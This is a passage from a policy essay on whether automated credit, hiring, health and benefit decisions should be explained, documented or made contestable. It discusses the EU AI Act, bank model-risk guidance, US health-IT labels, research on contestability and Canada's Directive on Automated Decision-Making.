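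A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its outcome data leave out the people who would receive refusal letters. Medicine mostly doesn't have this problem. A bank can fill part of the gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, if it is willing to accept the losses from defaults.

In *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, a 2022 reply, Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning accept the case against explaining single outputs but deny that accuracy is enough. They argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", an account of why their hospital relies on the system in the setting where they work. This amounts to documentation written for the overseer.

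### What the AI Act's file contains

The EU AI Act comes closest to writing this view into general law. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the bank's scoring model, the file would cover the model's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. It would also cover the model's logic and main design choices, the people the provider expects banks to score with it, and the data, including how the provider labelled and cleaned them. The file would include the tests, among them tests for discrimination, and the reasons for choosing the performance measures. It would also include the foreseeable risks, the human oversight arrangements and the changes the provider has made since launch.

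The provider of the hospital software would have had to write "cost" under the Annex IV entry "what the system is designed to optimise for". That might not have alarmed anyone, but it would have given an examiner something specific to question, which no patient's letter would have done.

Article 13 entitles the bank to a shorter document, the instructions for use, instead of this file. The instructions cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also help the bank interpret the scores and describe how to collect the event logs that Article 12 requires.

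Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the Act's minimum for logs is six months. If an applicant complains a year after being refused, the authority can read how the provider tested the model in general, but the log of her case may already have been deleted.

Article 72 is meant to keep the technical documentation up to date. It requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data, some of it from deployers, for as long as the system is in use, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider does this under a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed issuing guidance instead, which would leave providers with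 the same duty but give them more freedom over what the plan contains.

The 2026 Omnibus lets more companies submit a simplified file instead of a full one. Small and medium-sized companies already could, and "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up, now can too, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A new Article 4a also makes it easier to test for bias, though it doesn't require such tests. A provider or deployer may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data would not be enough. Without such data, nobody could have run the comparison that exposed the hospital software.

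The postponement to December 2027 covers Articles 11, 12, 13 and 18, but not Articles 72 and 86, which already apply as the amended Act is worded. The provider would therefore already need a monitoring plan, even though that plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider does not yet have to write. The arguments against applying Article 86 today are equally strong against applying Article 72.

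The exemption for systems already on the market also discourages upkeep. It ends when the design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas notes that the provider must then comply in full. A provider whose old scoring model is slowly losing accuracy therefore has a reason not to update it.

Expert scrutiny is also less certain under the Act than supporters of documentation assume. For most Annex III uses, including credit and hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body reads the file before the system goes on sale, though an authority may ask for it later.

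### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have kept files of this kind for much longer. *Model risk management* is the set of rules banks and insurers follow to document, validate and monitor their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few mentioned explainability by name, but a bank could hardly follow them with a model nobody understood. The guidelines require directors to know enough about the models to challenge them, and validators who took no part in building a model to judge whether its design is sound.

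The rules demand the most from the models least able to meet them. A model that nobody can explain gets a high risk rating when its use is important, and a high rating brings more frequent and thorough reviews. Models bought from outside make the rules harder to meet. Half the firms in a British survey cited in the paper only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. In the Emirates, a bank must treat a bought model as unfit for use if it does not fully understand it. The Japanese guidelines accept validation with the best information available.

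Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose loosening the requirement to explain while tightening other requirements. Banks would set a standard of explainability for each use, with a higher standard where customers or regulators will want reasons or where mistakes would have serious consequences. A developer who chose a complex model would have to justify it by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model did not meet the explainability standard but performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could still let the bank use it.

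Such a waiver would cover only a limited shortfall, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank might have to test often whether the model gives consistent results, let outsiders repeat the tests, monitor the model's outputs and install an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

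The paper is stricter about models that calculate how much capital (its own money) a bank must have to absorb losses. An error that lowers the result benefits the bank, which can then hold less capital, but endangers everyone else. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a tougher "output floor". Under the current floor, set by the international Basel III rules, a bank that uses its own models cannot report total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the floor for complex AI were 85%, for example, the bank would gain less from using the model and lose less if the model was wrong.

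These proposals come from four authors and do not bind any supervisor. A bank also has no case for a waiver unless its complex model predicts better than a readable one, and the paper itself cites Canadian work that casts doubt on whether complex models always do. In the EU, a waiver would not release the bank from its duty to customers either. Even if a supervisor accepted an opaque scoring model because of its test results, the GDPR would still require the bank to explain a fully automated refusal.

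Canada has gone furthest in putting such ideas into a final text. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from OSFI, the federal regulator of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Model documentation should cover the data, assumptions, methods, tests and limits on use, and name the experts whose judgement shaped the results. Each institution keeps an "evergreen" inventory that lists each model's current version, who approved it, its approved purposes, its known limitations and the date of its next review. Institutions review each model at regular intervals, and also when the model or its data change significantly or its performance falls below a set threshold.

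Companies asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added some for every stage of a model's life, according to the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*. How much explanation a model needs depends on its purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers. An institution may approve a model despite known weaknesses if it has compensating measures in place, or if the people responsible justify using it. This is looser than the waiver Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, because the model does not have to outperform a simpler one.

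The United States has moved the other way. Its 2011 guidance, which banks around the world used as a template, called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model" could understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new section on documentation is two sentences long and describes adequate documentation as helpful. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

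The new guidance keeps the emphasis on testing. It says banks should compare predictions with outcomes, monitor models in use, and apply the same principles to models from vendors who keep their code secret. For models whose theory is hard to assess, it suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. A good result in such a comparison can therefore substitute for an explanation of how the model works. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators plan to ask for information on both.

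All these rules share a weakness as protection for applicants, because they are aimed mainly at the lender's own losses. The American and Canadian texts both define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and the Canadian one expressly mentions the effect on the institution. A model that approves bad borrowers loses the bank money and will concern its validators, while the bank never sees the business it loses when a model refuses good borrowers. The Canadian guideline does include harm to customers in its rating of a model's risk, and it warns against biased data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines they reviewed do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models, and they think such guidelines should.

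### A label for hospital software

American health regulators tried a more public form of documentation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to the National Law Review. In late 2023 ONC finalised a transparency requirement for predictive AI in this software. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first such federal requirement.

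Developers had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists some of them: who developed and funded the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, whether it used particular demographic data, and the data used to train and test it. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description from inside the software. In a letter about the plan to abolish the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label.

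The label became compulsory in January 2025 and ends on 28 December 2026. ONC first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to take the label out of another. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cut only 14 criteria and revised seven. But the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), still removed the label and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

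According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that producing them discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for other regulators. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. This is a good answer to the point about clinicians, because if doctors ignore a page about training data, that is a reason not to show it to them, but the committee deciding whether to buy the tool may still need it. However, neither side seems to have counted how often a label led a hospital to reject or restrict a tool, which would be the best evidence of the labels' value.

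From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand it again with every model update. Many of these tools also fall outside federal medical device review, so their only remaining federal safeguard is a rule against discrimination.

The bank guidance and the hospital label show that documentation duties are politically vulnerable. Regulators can withdraw the duties they introduce, and no patient or borrower has a personal right to object in court. Parliaments can repeal individual rights too, but such a right let CK keep suing for years even though the Vienna city authorities opposed her.

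### How good the files are

Without rules on documentation, developers may leave out much of what guidelines recommend and report better performance than a hospital will get. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for twelve prediction models from Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, with fifteen published guidelines on what such documents should report. The typical document covered about 39% of the recommended items. Epic also supplied the sepsis system that Wong and colleagues tested in Michigan. The company had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers measured 0.63.

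Documentation tends to have gaps where a critical reader would look first. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, which are short public descriptions of AI models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Many of these developers are volunteers with no obligation to document their models, so the study is better evidence of habit than of what companies would write under threat of a fine.

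Public bodies do little better. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that Dutch central government organisations were using or trying out 433 AI systems, and that the public algorithm register, which was voluntary, listed only 5% of them. The UK made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, but by January 2025 it held only 33 records, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised as too few.

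New York City's experience suggests that a duty fails easily if organisations decide for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, employers who rely on certain automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can conclude that its tool has too little influence on its decisions for the law to apply.

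Even a complete file can become misleading when conditions change. Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models in 2017 to predict kidney injury in hospital patients, using one year of records from US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on the following nine years. The unaltered models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated that risk. A provider who updated its file only when it changed the software would have left the first year's results in place for the whole period.

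Supporters of documentation reply that these are failures of upkeep and enforcement, which can be remedied. Software developers already use systems that date and store every change to their code. A provider could attach test results to each version of a model in the same way and refuse to release a version that lacks them. The Canadian guideline addresses the kidney problem because a fall in performance triggers a review even if nobody has changed the model. It also has institutions keep retired models and their documentation for a set period.

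An auditor with that material can take a decision from the log, run the same inputs through the version in use that day and check whether the score is the same. She can also repeat the provider's tests on fresh cases, as the Michigan researchers did. This makes a false or outdated file risky for the provider, provided that the logs still exist and someone carries out an audit.

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system. If the documentation does not settle whether the system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system. A refused applicant has no right to read the documentation herself, but she can take her suspicion to one of these bodies.

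## The view that people need reasons and evidence instead

Even after a refused loan applicant reads her letter of explanation and a regulator reads the provider's whole file, neither may know whether the bank was right to refuse her. Some critics therefore think the duties to explain and to document are misdirected. They want the bank to justify the refusal under the rules that govern lending, and the applicant to have evidence that could overturn it.

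### Reasons a lender could defend

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A lender that sends them formally complies with the law, but the customer learns nothing she can act on. Developers use methods such as SHAP mainly to improve their own models. In earlier research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw the output of such methods were unsure how to interpret it.

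Górski's alternative starts from a philosophical distinction between how someone reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to explain how the law applies to the facts, not which neurons fired during the trial. A judge may need an expert witness and may nearly always follow the expert's opinion, but can't simply write in the judgment that an expert has decided. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

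The bank's justification would set out the facts of the case, the provisions of law and contract that apply to them, and an argument leading from these to the refusal. Górski bases this on Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. The argument can draw on Article 18(3), which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial circumstances. A bank could easily explain that it marked an applicant down for owning a dog, but it would struggle to justify doing so.

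The risk is that the stated reasons have little to do with the refusal. Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications, and he accepts that they sometimes invent facts, so he would add a layer of logical rules. But a bank employee can also find a respectable reason for a refusal that the bank's model based on something else. An appeal court can check a judge's reasons against the record of the case, and an applicant would need some comparable way to check the bank's.

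### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Another proposal would make the developer justify the whole system before it affects anybody. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, called this "unlawfulness by default". Developers would assess their own systems, and any that turned out to be high-risk would be presumed unlawful until a regulator approved them. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, developed the idea into a licence, which would require a developer to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

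They thought the draft AI Act was only a partial solution. It required an assessment before sale, but its list of high-risk uses was rigid, it contained no principle of fairness, and providers did not have to publish their justification. The final Act still lets most providers of credit and hiring systems assess their own systems, so a licence would add an outside examiner.

Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that regulators who wait too long may have only harmful options left. When Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, users who had come to depend on it suffered emotional distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was right, but that a licence would have avoided the dilemma. They would start licensing with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, and use the fees to help fund the regulators.

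A licensing hearing might have caught the American hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness, because the developer would have had to defend that choice. But such a hearing could not establish that a bank has the right salary on file for one applicant. For this reason, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the question of whether a model is sound from the question of whether a particular decision is correct. Experts can vouch for a model as a whole, but a person who challenges a single decision has to find the error themselves.

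### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what such a challenger has to show. They leave aside whether the bank's lending policy is fair and hold the bank to its own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it lends when the probability of repayment is above some threshold $\tau$. This gives three decisions to compare, where 1 means lending and 0 means refusing:

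- the decision the bank would make if it knew the future, $d^* = y$, where $y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay
- the decision her true details warrant, $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, where $p(x)$ is the real probability that someone with details $x$ repays
- the decision the bank makes, $\hat d(\tilde x) = 1$ if $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$, where $\tilde x$ is what the bank has on file and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate

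Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 87%, so the bank refuses the loan. If 93% of people with her details repay, the refusal breaks the bank's own policy. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "epistemically contestable". If 87% is the correct figure but she would have repaid, the bank followed its policy and still made a mistake. They call any decision that misjudges the person in this way "normatively contestable". Overturning this second kind of decision is harder, because she needs evidence that the model does not use.

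### Errors somewhere near her case

Many scholars expect explanations to help people show such errors. In 2018, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas gave the most detailed account of how this would work, in which a person compares the explanation with common sense and objects when the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this reasoning on three kinds of post-hoc explanation, using data on 1,000 German borrowers.

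They began with counterfactual explanations. One of their models refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Two almost identical requests should normally get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. The applicant will say the refusal was wrong, but it may have been correct, and approving the larger loan would then have been the mistake.

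In a simplified example, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their chance of repaying, and the bank should lend to anyone who scores 0.5 or more. A faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2 but would approve the same person at 0.26. A person with a 20% chance of repaying has no claim to the loan, even though the refusal looks arbitrary.

LIME, a feature attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For the same German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, meaning that asking for a larger loan improved the odds. Most people would expect the opposite. If they are right, and the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates near this case must be wrong. Every decision might still be right, because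 if the threshold is 50%, for example, a model that estimates 80% when the truth is 60% still approves the right person.

Anchors, the last method, searches for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people. One simple model refused everyone who had a certain type of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone might object that applicants with good savings should get such long loans. Ten of the borrowers used to train the model met the conditions for refusal and had good savings, so if the objection is sound, the model is wrong about them.

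Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby. That goes slightly too far, because their counterexample involves a person to whom the rule of thumb does not apply. If the rule is correct and covers the applicant herself, her own refusal was wrong. But she could conclude this from the rule alone, since she already knew the bank had refused her. The Anchor adds only that her savings made no difference.

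The loan of 1,344 came from a model that Freiesleben and colleagues had allowed to overfit, so it learned quirks of its training data. It judged 68% of applicants correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. A bank's validators should catch a model like that, so the example does not show how often such conflicts arise. The logical point also holds for good models, since nearly all of them make some errors.

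### Three kinds of evidence that could change the result

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, and the refused loan can illustrate each.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the provider trains 100 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 40 are. Whichever is true, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, if a share $a$ of the models would approve her,

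$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(a,\,1-a)$$

She would learn that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for someone to look at her file again. It is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the 40 models with results in her favour may be the wrong ones. Agreement among models would also be weak evidence that a result is correct, since models trained on the same data can have the same error.

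An applicant has a much stronger case when the bank's data about her are wrong. Suppose the bank has her income as £28,000, but her payslips prove that she earns £34,000. Her earlier letter gave £33,000 as the income needed for approval, so the bank's model would approve her with the correct figure. The bank could object only by questioning the model it relies on. She may not be able to find such an error unaided, because the bank also collects data she never supplied, such as a court record for someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let applicants see all the data used about them and run the model with corrected values.

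Finally, the applicant may have a decisive fact that the model does not take into account, such as a signed contract for a job that starts next month at twice her salary. Given the contract, the refusal can be wrong even if the data on file are accurate and the model is sound. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more information are, on average, at least as accurate, provided that the bank makes the best possible use of it. In practice, the bank has no model that includes job contracts, so the applicant must persuade an employee that hers matters. She will also mention the new job but leave out facts that could hurt her application, such as a baby due in spring. The proof does not cover information that one side has selected, so the bank would have to ask its own questions.

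If the refusal was fully automated, her GDPR right to give her side should already let her tell the bank about the new job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that the right to an explanation could also cover test runs of the model and disagreement between models. They say standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply, but the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a counterfactual might be enough.

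### Challenges that a counterfactual can support

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for ethical objections, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave out. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same. He doesn't need to prove that the model misjudged his abilities, because the employer was not allowed to take race into account.

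A counterfactual is usually only part of the case for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed after he took personality tests. To complain of discrimination, he needed to know that a better test result would have changed the outcome. He also had to show that his disorder explained the result and did not affect his work, and he had reports from previous jobs to support this.

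A counterfactual can also help people work out which facts to raise when they challenge a prediction. In an invented example, a health model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain too little iron, so it is reasonable for the model to link them to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. Once he knows that his diet made the difference, he can argue that the link does not apply to him.

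Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to find incorrect data. If a bank has miscalculated someone's ratio of debt to income, a letter about her years of employment won't reveal the error. Showing her the record is simpler and more reliable.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the two sides applying different standards. Huang and Grote ask whether information is strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it should overturn the decision. A bank that would have approved a loan of 1,382 should probably review its refusal of 1,344, even if it then confirms the refusal.

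The applicant still needs to be given the right counterfactual. A bank that expects a complaint has good reason to mention her income and leave out her sex. Combinations of characteristics make this worse, because being a white man might have helped someone even if being white or being a man alone would not. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from a case worker.

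### The record of 168 disputes

*Beyond Explanation* by Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, offers the main empirical evidence that people challenging automated decisions need more than an explanation. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over such decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if the challenger won in court, obtained a settlement of at least $50,000 or got a regulator to rule against the organisation. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. In that one case, California restored unemployment benefits after a public outcry, so evidence played no part.

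Good explanations seemed to make no difference. Four challengers had received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. Among challengers with evidence, between 92% and 94% succeeded whether the explanation was good, partial or missing.

Stewart says that selection probably explains much of the gap. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the evidence is weaker than they hoped, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and gave the same answer on access for 47, which shows the coding was consistent but doesn't show that another person would have agreed.

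The coding rules add to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims remained general, so the access rating partly measures how strong a case was. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet is coded as a success with full access, but she had to sue because the company would not explain her score, so access was the result of her challenge rather than the reason it succeeded.

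The group without access is also small and mixed. The full list of cases contains 14 completed disputes in this group, not 11, apparently because it includes three that the text treats as having had evidence. In another three, drivers for Uber and Lyft lost because their contracts required private arbitration, and better evidence might not have changed that result. None of the credit cases without access had ended, so the figures don't show how a refused borrower would do without evidence.

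Access did not guarantee success either. Eight cases with access were lost, six of them against online platforms whose algorithms the courts had examined. Stewart attributes those six losses to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The study therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that people rarely win without evidence, but it can't show how many more would win if the law gave them some.

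### A right to test the model

Stewart proposes such a law. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to use a test version of the system, change the inputs up to 50 times and see the score each time. The organisation would have to provide the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour.

The refused borrower might suspect that the model penalizes hourly pay. She enters the same income as a yearly salary, and her score rises from 580 to 605, above the bank's minimum. Under Stewart's rules, she has grounds for appeal if a change reverses the outcome or moves her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking of applicants (more than 5 if she is close to the cutoff). She also has grounds if a series of at least three changes fits a known pattern of discrimination.

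The bank would then have to justify the difference. It might argue that people on hourly pay are more likely to lose income, and an adjudicator would decide whether that reason was acceptable. Regulators would list in advance which kinds of change should not normally matter, such as the spelling of a name. This design fits the reasoning of Freiesleben and colleagues, because a suspicious difference leads to an appeal rather than an automatic loan.

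Gaming is the most obvious objection. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a complex model. He also points out that American civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 with paired applications that differ only in a trait such as race, without the gaming that people predicted. But a dishonest applicant needs only six queries to find, to the nearest £500, the lowest income between £28,000 and £60,000 that would get her the loan. A counterfactual letter could reveal the same figure in one sentence, and a bank that checks payslips faces little risk from either. The risk is greater for details that nobody verifies. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn, which could widen inequality.

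Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as companies have done with emissions tests. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests and punish any difference in treatment. For fraud detection, where the people asking may be the criminals, he would have licensed representatives do the testing instead.

Privacy and trade secrets are both reasons to allow fewer queries. Huang and Grote warn that people can use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information, and that the known protections work only if queries are limited. But every limit makes an honest person less likely to find the evidence she needs. Stewart notes that one applicant would see only scores, not the model's workings, but rates the risk from groups who pool their queries as medium to high. One proposed safeguard is a cap of ten queries a month across all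 of a person's applications. At that rate, 50 queries would take five months, although Stewart expects the process to take days or weeks.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be burdensome and expose company information. They answer that if an organisation can't support a proper challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision. This argument is persuasive for a mortgage or a disability benefit, but much less so for an advertisement. Stewart would give full testing rights in areas such as criminal justice, health care, jobs, housing and credit, more limited rights in insurance and education, and only overall statistics for advertising and recommendations.

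## The view that the duty should depend on the stakes

Stewart's plan to vary testing rights with the stakes resembles a compromise that many lawmakers have made over explanation. Under that compromise, organisations publish general information about how they make minor decisions and owe an individual explanation only for serious ones.

Courts were grading procedures by importance long before AI. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a government owes someone depends on what she stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost. Suppose a letter of explanation costs £2, and one letter in a thousand leads someone to correct a wrong decision. If $q$ is that chance, $L$ the loss that a correction prevents and $c$ the cost of a letter, then letters are worth sending when

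$$qL > c$$

With these invented figures, the loss has to exceed £2,000. A disability benefit easily passes and a parking permit doesn't.

The formula leaves out Kate Vredenburgh's point that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to plan, even when the decision was correct. A defender of the compromise can count this as a further benefit of explanation, and it also grows with the stakes, since people plan less around minor decisions such as a parking permit. People also have limited attention, so someone who receives reasons for every decision may read none of them.

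### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has the clearest version of this compromise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not private companies. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign each decision. Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels:

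- Level I (up to 25% of the maximum score): little or no impact, usually brief and reversible
- Level II (26–50%): moderate impact, likely to be short-term and reversible
- Level III (51–75%): high impact, often ongoing and hard to reverse
- Level IV (76–100%): very high impact, often irreversible and perpetual

At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation. At Level II and above, it must also give the client a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. The client doesn't have to ask for it, which avoids the main weakness of the European rights.

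The Treasury Board amended the Directive in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), set out what each explanation should contain. The general one would describe the system's role, the data it uses and their sources, the criteria it applies, its output, the main factors behind a decision and the results of any reviews or audits. It would also tell people how to challenge a decision, where appropriate.

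The explanation sent with a refusal would give the reason for the decision, the main factors behind the system's output, and how officers used that output. A letter might say that the system gave a claim a low score mainly because the claimant's record showed only 380 hours of work, and that the officer relied on the score without checking the hours. The last detail is especially useful because it tells the claimant that no one has checked the figure she thinks is wrong.

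The explanation duty has only two grades, although there are four levels. The kind of explanation owed to a refused applicant depends only on which side of the 25% threshold the system falls. Someone refused by a Level IV system is therefore entitled to the same kind of letter as someone refused by a Level II system. The higher levels add other protections. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval before use.

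The trigger also misses people whom a system may harm without denying them anything. Canada's employment department has a model that identifies unemployment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. If the model wrongly includes a claimant's case and nobody recalculates it, she may go on receiving too little. This may not count as denying her a benefit, so she may never get a letter.

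### How a system gets its level

Departments score their own systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a benefits system scores 49 risk points. That is 29% of the maximum, so the system is at Level II and every refused claimant gets reasons. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls to

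$$49 \times 0.85 = 41.65$$

This is 24.6% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level I, where a general explanation on a website is enough. One of the mitigation questions is whether the system produces reasons for its decisions. A department can therefore earn points for producing reasons and end up at a level where the Directive doesn't require it to send them.

The weights are also a problem, because questions about the data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the impact on people. A system with the worst possible answers about its impact and the type of decision would score 60 points on those sections, or 36%. It would need about 26 more points from other sections to reach Level III, even if its decisions were irreversible. The score therefore measures the risk of the whole project, which is not quite the same as how much one person stands to lose.

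Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never examined how its system treats disabled applicants may therefore get a lower level than one that has looked and found a problem. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out.

Departments must publish their final assessments, so outsiders can dispute the answers, and the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance. Outside experts must also review systems at Level II and above. But if a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, the system doesn't get the expert review that would be most likely to catch the mistake.

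### How far departments comply

Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had at first submitted only one impact assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. More followed, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the department responsible for immigration. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply with the Directive.

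In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first version of the government's public AI register, released in November 2025. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appeared in it. Government staff were the users of 86% of the systems, and about a fifth of the systems used personal information. Many entries mentioned no risks or limitations. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

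The register can't show what share of departments comply. Many of its systems search documents or draft text and make no decisions about anyone, so they may need no impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* also acknowledges that the government compiled this version from existing records, so a missing department may have no AI or may have no records that the compilers used. A better test, which none of this evidence includes, would be to check how many of a sample of refusal letters contain the required reasons.

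The 2024 draft would have made checking easier. Departments would have had to record complaints and the occasions when staff overruled a system, and the Treasury Board Secretariat would have published a yearly summary of departments' reports. Enforcement remains internal, however. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores the Directive, but a refused applicant who never receives reasons has no claim under the Directive and would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

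### Four other places to draw the line

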